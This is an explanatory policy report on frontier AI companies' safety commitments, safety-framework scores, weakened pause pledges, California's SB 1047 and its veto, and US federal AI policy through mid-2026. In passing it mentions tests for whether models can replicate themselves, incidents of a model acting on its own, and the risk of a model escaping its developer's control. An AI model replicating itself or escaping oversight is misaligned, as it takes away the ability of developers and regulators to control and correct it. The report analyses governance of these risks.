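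Whether Google and OpenAI broke the White House commitments is debatable. The companies had promised reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope", which excluded models no more powerful than the existing frontier. OpenAI's defence fits that wording. Google's is weaker because the commitments make no exception for experimental releases, but they also set no deadline, so Google could still say it had delivered its report. With no regulator or court to settle either point, each company interpreted its own promise.

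xAI's handling of its framework is harder to defend. The company published a draft in February 2025, in time for the French summit, and undertook to finish it within three months, but the final version appeared only in August. By then xAI had removed specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. The final framework does set some numerical limits, for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). But a threshold that a company can delete after its model has passed it offers outsiders very little protection.

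Companies have a mixed record on the Seoul promise to publish a framework, which had a clear deadline. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung are neither among these six nor among the twelve companies that had published one. In June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework of their own.

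### How much the frameworks promise

A company can meet the Seoul deadline with a framework that commits it to very little. To check for this, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, decides which are acceptable and responds to them, and who internally is responsible. The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion, giving less credit for phrases such as "we may consider" than for firm commitments.

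Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%. The median score was 18%, and Cohere's was the lowest at 8%. A framework that combined the best provision any company had written for each criterion would score 54%, so the median company could triple its score by adopting commitments that its competitors had already made.

The frameworks are so vague that a breach is difficult to prove. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most thresholds use unquantified phrases such as "meaningful uplift". No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. None scored above 50% for its policy on halting development when safeguards fall short. xAI, one of the four companies that scored 50%, wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable".

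The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose a standard that other industries took decades to reach. They also judged only the documents, so a company that tests carefully will score badly if it writes little down, and a well-written document will score well even if the company ignores it. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

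### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies on their practices as well as their documents, using experts' standards rather than the companies' own promises. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to the treatment of whistleblowers. Staff gathered mostly public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

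On the scorecard, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The weakest area was existential safety, meaning preparation for AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. No company scored above a D+ in that area.

The institute's choice of judges may reflect its own campaigning on AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several of the judges share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies with open models, whose customers can build in their own safety controls. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. The ranking is probably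 more reliable than the grades, since a strict panel should be strict with everyone. However, companies that publish little or skip the survey will still look worse.

The next table compares the three assessments for nine developers. The first results column comes from Wang and colleagues, the second from Stelling and colleagues, and the third from the institute.

| Developer | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | Score for safety framework | Index grade, summer 2026 |
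|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

OpenAI and Anthropic lead on all three measures. Google does much better on what it publishes about its practices than on the commitments in its framework, because the framework relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

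### The pledges to pause

The institute's reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. The companies did this in different ways, and some left themselves more discretion than others.

Anthropic once described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. But version 2.2, from May 2025, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In February 2026, version 3 replaced the promise to pause with what the reviewers describe as a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do.

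Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, lets the company justify going ahead partly by how its "model capabilities and risk mitigations compare to those of relevant competitors". If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve it. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are more ambitious than what Anthropic commits to doing alone. Jared Kaplan's remark to TIME about rivals "blazing ahead" is therefore consistent with the company's written rules.

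OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to the risks from other companies' models, provided that the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other company's. This loosens OpenAI's pledge, but the company is still committed to halting development at the "Critical" level.

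The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Under version 3.1, from April 2026, the company may release a model once "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, and the framework does not specify which body that is. Meta's earlier framework committed the company to stop development if safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Meta could therefore continue if another developer's model already posed the same danger. Under Meta's replacement framework, also from April 2026, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve a model or require more safeguards.

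Anthropic and OpenAI openly refer to rivals in their rules, and Meta's old test did so indirectly. The evidence that competition influenced Google DeepMind is weaker, although one reviewer thought the same pattern applied to "all the developers".

A company that blames its rivals is partly making the case for enforcement. If it pauses alone, it bears the cost of the delay and loses customers to companies that continue, so *c*, the cost of the safety work, is very large. A rule that stopped every developer at the same threshold would reduce *c* and add a penalty. The companies have asked for something similar. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All of them made this conditional on leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping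 at the same time on verifiable terms. None offered to pause first, and the institute criticizes the proposals for not defining what would start or end a pause.

Competition is also a convenient excuse for a company that simply wants to keep selling, so a company's position on binding rules is a better guide to its motives. The institute reports that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. If a company says it can't pause without common rules and then lobbies against them, its explanation is less credible.

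None of the four necessarily broke the Seoul commitments by rewriting its policy, since those commitments allow changes that a company explains in public. But Zhu's *Silent Revision* documents some revisions that were never announced. Even an announced change undermines a pause pledge more than it would most other promises. The pledge doesn't constrain a company while its models are far from the threshold, so its value depends entirely on whether the company still keeps it when a model gets close.

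### Promises kept without a penalty

Companies kept many promises that nobody could enforce. Six of the 16 White House signatories met at least two-thirds of the indicators. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. Twelve companies published frameworks, several of them more detailed than the Seoul text required. In 2026 Anthropic also held back Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, because it judged the model too dangerous to release without tight restrictions. The public didn't get a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, until June.

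The differences between companies are a greater problem for the enforcement explanation. OpenAI scored 83% on the White House commitments and Apple 13%, although both faced an expected penalty of zero. Weak enforcement explains why low scorers could stay that way, but it cannot explain why OpenAI did so much more than Apple, because it was the same for both. That difference has to come from what each company gained by doing the work, how much money and effort the work took, or how well the commitments fitted its business.

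This suggests that a penalty would change behavior most at companies such as xAI and Mistral, which have done the least voluntarily. It would also affect the leaders, mainly on the promises that are most expensive to keep. Anthropic and OpenAI rank highest in all three assessments, but both have loosened their pledges to pause.

Concern for reputation can partly substitute for penalties. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was affecting discussions inside the companies and that more than half now took part, though few had shown interest at first. He has an obvious interest in believing the survey works. xAI, which had answered the survey for the previous edition, did not answer this one and fell from fourth place to seventh. Public grading puts much more pressure on companies that want to look responsible than on a company willing to accept an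 F.

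## What would California's SB 1047 have required, and why was it vetoed?

In 2024, California nearly gave such promises legal force. Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and keep unreasonably dangerous models off the market. In the press release *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Wiener presented the bill as formalising safety tests the companies had already publicly promised. It passed the Assembly 48–16 and the Senate 30–9, according to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

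### Which models and which harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further) would have taken on the same duties if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations, so legislators were writing rules for models that did not yet exist. From 2027 a state agency could have revised the computing thresholds, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amounts, apart from inflation adjustments.

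The duties concerned "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Harm on the same scale also counted if a model caused it with little human supervision, through conduct that would be a serious crime if a person committed it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

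### What developers would have had to do

Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol, much like the frameworks that several companies already publish. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. That requirement would have ruled out much of the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues later found in the companies' frameworks. The developer would also have had to publish the protocol, with redactions for public safety and trade secrets, and any material change within 30 days.

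The shutdown duty would have covered training and every copy of the model the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running.

Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation.

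The bill would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a statement of compliance for the state's Attorney General within 30 days of a model's release and every year afterwards. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. From January 2026, they would also have had to hire an independent auditor each year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

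The bill would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who took concerns to the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner. This protection would have covered reports of an unreasonable risk even if the employer had broken no law. The bill would also have required cloud companies to identify any customer that bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

### Before harm and after it

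The Attorney General's strongest financial penalty would have been a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. It would have applied only if a violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be catastrophic, but the state could not have fined a developer for skipping a required test if no such harm or threat resulted.

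| Breach | Before any harm or imminent threat | After harm, or once a threat is imminent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer has no adequate protocol, skips tests or an audit, or cannot shut its model down | Court order, but no fine | Court order, damages, and a fine of 10% or 30% of computing cost |
| Developer releases a model with an unreasonable risk | Court order, but no fine | The same |
| Developer retaliates against a whistleblower | Court order and a penalty under the state's Labor Code | The same, plus damages |
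| Auditor knowingly misrepresents its findings | Fines of up to $10 million in total | The same, plus damages |
| Cloud company fails to identify customers | Fines of up to $10 million in total | The same, plus damages |

The hypothetical developer described earlier gained about $19 million by skipping a week of testing. Suppose its model took $1 billion of computing to train, so that the maximum first fine is $100 million. If the state is certain to discover the breach, but the breach has only a 1% chance of causing harm or an imminent threat, the expected fine is $1 million. A court might also award damages, but even a $500 million award would add only $5 million to the expected cost, so the company would still gain about $13 million by skipping the tests.

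A court order was therefore the main way to stop a developer in time. The final text did not make such an order conditional on harm, although Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) mistakenly described lawsuits as possible only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) called the power "a vector for overreach". But Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsoring groups, says California courts grant such orders only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. A missing document would probably not qualify. The Attorney General would also have had to learn of the danger before release, but developers had up to 30 days after release to submit the compliance statement. In practice, early action would have depended on whistleblowers and incident reports.

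### How the legislature weakened the bill

An early version of the bill defined covered models by computing power alone. Legislators added the $100 million condition because computing gets cheaper. Without it, Brookings explained, the bill would eventually have covered small companies. In his blog post *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, considered the new definition a severe weakening.

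The Assembly committee made the bill stricter in some respects in June. It removed an exemption that let developers certify, before training, that a model would have no dangerous capabilities. It also made audits compulsory from 2028. Developers would have needed a certificate from an accredited private auditor before releasing a model, which came close to licensing.

The August amendments reversed much of that. Audits would start two years earlier, but the auditor could no longer block a release, and the developer would not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations. Legislators also scrapped the proposed Frontier Model Division, a specialist office that would have reviewed developers' certifications and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. Some of its work went to an existing agency. Scrapping the division probably lowered *p*, because the Attorney General would have had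 less expert help in spotting a breach.

The rules on fines changed most. Under the June version, according to the committee's summary, the state could have sought a fine for any violation but could have obtained a court order only in cases of harm or imminent threat. The final text limited fines to those cases and dropped the condition for court orders. Anthropic had asked for less enforcement before harm occurred, and Wiener told TechCrunch that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments", as Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported.

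Legislators also replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk with a duty to take "reasonable care". Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, and Brookings expected the change to bring more legal certainty but less rigour. A court could have considered how a developer's protocol compared with those of its rivals. That would have pushed laggards to catch up, but it might have excused a company that lowered its standards if all its rivals had done so too. Legislators removed the threat of perjury charges as well. The August version was stronger in one respect, because it required developers to publish their protocols instead of only sending them to the state.

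### Supporters and opponents

Anthropic described the amended bill as halfway between its own proposal and the original, and concluded, without certainty, that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs. Its main argument was that nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its safety practices or test results. It also argued that the law needed "harder incentives" because, with transparency alone, companies could adopt very weak plans and face only public disapproval. This argument is nearly the same as the enforcement explanation, but Anthropic had also lobbied to narrow enforcement before harm occurred. It said that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so it preferred liability for bad outcomes to detailed rules.

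OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter quoted by Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow progress and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should write the rules. Wiener's office replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision. OpenAI had itself proposed licensing in 2023, which would have been far stricter than the bill, and its preference for federal law exposed it to little regulation while Congress was passing none. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had also raised concerns, and that Meta warned California would become unfavourable to AI development.

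Elon Musk backed the bill but said it was a "tough call" (Fortune, 2024). His company xAI later had one of the weakest safety records of any major developer, so an executive's support for regulation is a poor predictor of how the company will behave without it.

The most detailed political opposition came from California Democrats in Congress. Eight of them wrote to Newsom on 15 August, and Nancy Pelosi separately opposed the bill. After the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again, saying that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and that the tests and standards the bill relied on were underdeveloped. They feared that developers would stop releasing models openly, which would hurt small firms and researchers. They also argued that controls on the physical materials for weapons would do more good, since anyone could download a model released in another state.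 They did support the whistleblower protections and public reporting.

Their technical objection has merit, because a court would have struggled to decide what counted as reasonable care when experts disagreed about how to measure risk. But the objection applies much less to a duty to publish a plan and follow it, and hardly at all to a duty to report stolen model weights.

Some other objections misdescribed the bill. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, warned that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" would suffer, although few of them could spend $100 million on computing. Li also argued that the shutdown duty would kill open models, because developers cannot recall downloaded copies. Brookings found the wording ambiguous at the time, and the final version limited the duty to models the developer controls. Open release would still have carried some legal risk. Brookings noted that a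 determined person could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous model openly.

Supporters included Jack Shanahan, who formerly headed the Pentagon's AI centre, and three campaign groups that sponsored the bill. The Assembly committee opened its analysis with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who wrote that the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

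### Testing the veto message

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He agreed, however, that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that the state might need to act without Congress.

The bill covered models according to their cost and computing power, but Newsom thought that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He was right that size is a rough proxy for danger. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model that developers could reach a given level of performance with less computing than before. The state agency could have lowered the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million condition would still have excluded a cheap and dangerous model. But size only determined which developers had to assess their models, while the ban on release depended on the risk itself.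 A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also starts from 10²⁶ operations, so he evidently came to accept a computing threshold.

Newsom used the same point to argue that the bill might give the public a "false sense of security", but he offered no evidence for this prediction about public opinion. The veto left large models unregulated as well as the small ones that the bill would not have covered. Legislators had left out small developers largely to protect startups, the group that critics such as Li said the bill would harm. A second law could have addressed this omission if it was dangerous.

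Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone used a model in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. It applied strict standards, he wrote, to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. The setting does largely determine the harm when a model screens job applicants or assesses loans. It matters less when a model can help someone build a biological weapon, because that person will ignore any rule against using it that way. Mowshowitz made this argument after the veto, pointing out that nobody could enforce restrictions on what users do with a model that its developer had built unsafely. Newsom's description was also misleading about who had to comply, because a company that merely used a large model to summarise emails would have had no duties under the bill.

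Finally, Newsom wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He mentioned work by the federal AI Safety Institute and California's own agencies. But good evidence about future models is inherently scarce, and the Assembly committee had quoted a think tank's warning that regulators who wait for concrete harm will almost certainly act too late. The bill would have produced some of the missing evidence through test records, audits and incident reports. A lack of evidence is a reason to require more reporting, even if it is also a reason to be cautious about a strict safety standard.

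Nothing in Newsom's veto message suggests that he rejected outside enforcement in principle. He did not criticise the audits, shutdown duty, whistleblower protections or fines, and he wrote that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". He opened by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and the industry's threat to leave may have influenced him more than he admitted.

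### "Trust but verify"

Newsom asked three experts for advice on what to do instead: Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill; Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their group's *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025, set out principles for legislators without endorsing or rejecting any bill.

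The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Developers know their own technology best, so policy should draw on their expertise, but others must be able to check their claims. The group took this lesson partly from the tobacco and oil industries, which had held evidence of harm that the public did not see. It did not accuse AI companies of the same motives, and acknowledged that many had published safety frameworks. It also reported that in a 2024 index of major developers, the average score for transparency about reducing risks was 31%.

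Bommasani and colleagues recommended several ways to check companies' claims. Independent evaluators should have legal protection, because terms of service often let companies ban researchers who expose flaws. Whistleblower laws might cover dangerous breaches of a company's own policy as well as breaches of law. Developers should report harmful incidents to the government under criteria that start narrow, so that important reports do not get lost among trivial ones. They considered disclosure often insufficient without verification and called third-party risk assessment "essential", but did not specifically propose compulsory audits.

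The report's view of evidence was closer to that of the bill's supporters than to Newsom's. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that policymakers could rely on modelling, experiments and history as well as observed harm, just as people can know that a nuclear weapon would be destructive without seeing one explode. They also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Most of this evidence came from the companies' own reports.

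They partly agreed with Newsom on model size. They advised against using computing power alone, but thought it could serve as a simple first filter for identifying developers that deserved closer scrutiny. They also warned against general measures of company size, because a small firm such as DeepSeek can build an influential model. SB 53's revenue threshold is hard to reconcile with that advice.

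The report discussed punishment much less. It noted that fines deter misuse of pesticides, but proposed no penalties for AI developers. Its main contribution was to verification, rather than to duty or sanction.

### What the successor dropped, and what the veto explains

SB 53 left out three of the main duties in SB 1047: hiring outside auditors, maintaining the ability to shut a model down, and meeting a direct safety standard, which included both a duty of reasonable care and a ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. Companies instead have to follow frameworks they write themselves. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. That is plausible, since Newsom objected to none of these duties in his veto message, and SB 53 kept the computing threshold he did object to.

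The veto cannot explain most of the lapses that came before it or soon afterwards, because SB 1047 would have come too late to prevent them. OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4o months before the legislature passed the bill. Wang and colleagues' evidence on the White House commitments ends in December 2024, and the bill would probably have taken effect on 1 January 2025, as California laws normally do the year after they are signed. The audits and the fines for harm would not have applied until 2026. The absence of any binding law could still have contributed to these lapses.

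Even in 2025, the bill would have prohibited less than it might seem. It did not require a public system card for each model, so OpenAI could have published none for GPT-4.1 and still complied, provided it sent the Attorney General a compliance statement if the model was large enough to need one. A statement as late as Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have met the 30-day deadline.

The bill would have made more difference to xAI, assuming Grok 4 passed the size thresholds. The company would have needed a finished protocol instead of a draft. It could still have deleted the protocol's thresholds that Grok 4 exceeded, but the protocol would have had to explain how xAI made such changes, and a weaker protocol would have counted against the company in court. But without harm or an imminent threat, xAI would have faced no fine.

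The veto's clearest effect is on audits. Under SB 1047, every covered developer would have had to hire an auditor during 2026. The developer would have chosen and paid the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the reform. But the state would have had to issue binding rules on auditors' independence by January 2027, and it could have fined auditors who lied. The audits promised under the White House accord carry no such penalties.

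## What did the US federal government stop requiring in 2025, and what has it required since?

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the main federal rule aimed at frontier AI developers, which required them to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the Commerce Department. That rule was in force when OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and argued that the federal government should write the rules for AI. For nearly 17 months after the revocation, the Trump administration required almost nothing of these companies and tried to stop the states from requiring more. In June 2026 it forced two Anthropic models off the market, and it has since drawn the leading developers into testing and audit schemes that are officially voluntary.

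### What developers had to report

President Biden created the reporting duty in an executive order of 30 October 2023. The order required the Commerce Department to collect information from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a general-purpose model that could seriously threaten national security or public safety (Federal Register, 2023). The company had to describe its training plans, who held the model's weights and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests, including tests of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons or could replicate itself. Until Commerce chose other criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the figure California's legislators later used, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters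 also had to report their clusters.

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War–era defence law (Mercatus Center), to require safety reports. The act lets a president demand information about whether American industry can supply the military. The Commerce Department therefore had to present the reports as a survey of industry. In a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), it argued that arms makers would build AI into their products and that the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure. A company could have challenged in court whether that reasoning covered tests for self-replication.

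The act did give the government powers of investigation. The U.S. Code section *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* lets officials inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony. Anybody who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is tiny compared with the $19 million that the hypothetical developer gained by skipping a week of tests. But an executive sentenced to prison would have to serve the time personally, and a court could have ordered the company to produce the reports.

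But the reporting rules only required companies to disclose the results of tests they had run, not to run any. The rules also gave the government no power to delay a release, however bad the results. Commerce treated the reports as confidential, so outsiders could not compare them with the companies' system cards.

The department carried out only the first stage. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. That September, four months before Trump returned to office, it proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports, under which companies would have reported their plans for the next six months and answered follow-up questions within 30 days. The department expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. It also acknowledged that the reporting threshold "currently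 exceeds all or virtually all models in use".

### The retreat of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office. According to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), Trump counted the reporting requirement among his predecessor's "radical practices" and thought it could slow innovation and give China the lead in AI.

Three days later Trump signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It required officials to review all agency actions taken under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered "America's global AI dominance". Agencies that could not do so immediately had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The new order placed no duties on developers. It described Biden's policies as barriers to innovation but gave no example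 of a project that the reporting duty had delayed.

A few hundred hours of paperwork is a negligible cost for a company that spends $100 million on training a model. The more serious argument for revoking the reporting duty was that the Commerce Department could have expanded it, by lowering the thresholds or asking about more topics, without going back to Congress.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the department's US AI Safety Institute, which tested models by agreement with their developers, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as MeriTalk reported, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such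 as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), and would also look for foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems.

Observers disagreed about how much this changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change as the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) thought the name marked a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The change did little to weaken enforcement, since the institute had never been able to compel anybody and had access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models only by agreement. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noted that those agreements left out other frontier developers and did not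 provide for publicly reporting the tests. Carvao's point applies more to the choice of what to test, because a risk that nobody has yet demonstrated, such as a model escaping its developer's control, fits poorly into a programme defined by demonstrable risks.

Meanwhile, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of the budget bill. Senators recast it as a condition on federal funding, then voted 99–1 on 1 July 2025 to drop it. Later that month, the administration published its AI Action Plan, which called for more federal pressure on state regulation and fewer burdens on developers. Just Security reported that some safety advocates gave many of its recommendations qualified support. The plan proposed that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with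 their developers, but it did not require developers to take part.

On 11 December 2025 Trump used an executive order to attempt some of what Congress had refused to do. The order directed the Attorney General to sue states over AI laws that the Justice Department considered unconstitutional, and it revived funding conditions much like those the Senate had rejected (Orrick, *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order*, 2025). It gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to list "onerous" state laws (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The order's reasons included the "patchwork" of different state rules, according to the law firm DWT (2025), which considered it certain that states would challenge any concrete step. The administration had delayed and revised an earlier draft after opposition in Congress, including from some Republicans,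 according to another law firm, MoFo (2025).

Complying with different rules in different states costs companies money, but a single federal standard would solve that problem as well as having no standard would. The order targeted state laws before any federal standard existed to replace them, though it called for the president's advisers to seek one from Congress. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order.

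### Two models withdrawn

The administration's approach changed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws by itself. On 2 June, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order on early government access to such models. It directed agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies would then design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

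An earlier outline had allowed 90 days. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) described the shorter period and a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" as more favourable to industry. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued that the order set up the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. The Congressional Research Service identified the likely gaps: a major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks.

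Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and its public version, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) described a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but American users lost access too, presumably because Anthropic could not reliably tell them apart. The company restored the models on 1 July, after 19 days.

On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, gives this account and concludes that the supposedly voluntary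 programme was really a system of compulsory approval. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank FAI, reached the same conclusion.

### How a voluntary scheme coerces

A company can refuse a voluntary request without legal risk and still have good reason to agree, if the official making the request controls something else the company needs. The federal government can restrict exports of a model, and it also buys AI for its own agencies. The Defense Department had been trying since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models.

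The choice resembles the deterrence calculation. Let *k* be the cost of agreeing to the request, *L* the loss if the government retaliates, and *r* the amount by which refusing raises the chance of retaliation. The company agrees if *k* < *rL*. The hypothetical developer above expects its new model to earn $1 billion a year, so for a full 30-day delay, *k* is about $82 million. If it fears that refusing could lead to a six-month ban, *L* is $500 million, and it will agree if refusing raises the chance of a ban by more than about 16 percentage points.

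A 19-day ban would cost this developer only $52 million, less than the delay would. If it knew that any ban would be that short, it would do better to refuse. But Anthropic could not know on 12 June when it would get its models back, and OpenAI had to decide on its own launch while Anthropic's models were still unavailable. Much of the pressure to agree therefore comes from not knowing how long a ban would last. This calculation also leaves out a company's other reasons to agree, including sincere concern about cyberattacks or a wish to learn what government testers would find.

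Export controls, unlike the June framework, are formally compulsory. Under the 2018 law that governs them, a wilful breach can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison. The controls also took effect before Anthropic had earned much from Fable, whereas fines and lawsuits usually come later. On timing alone, the controls were the most effective sanction any government had used against a frontier developer.

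### Unpublished powers and known rules

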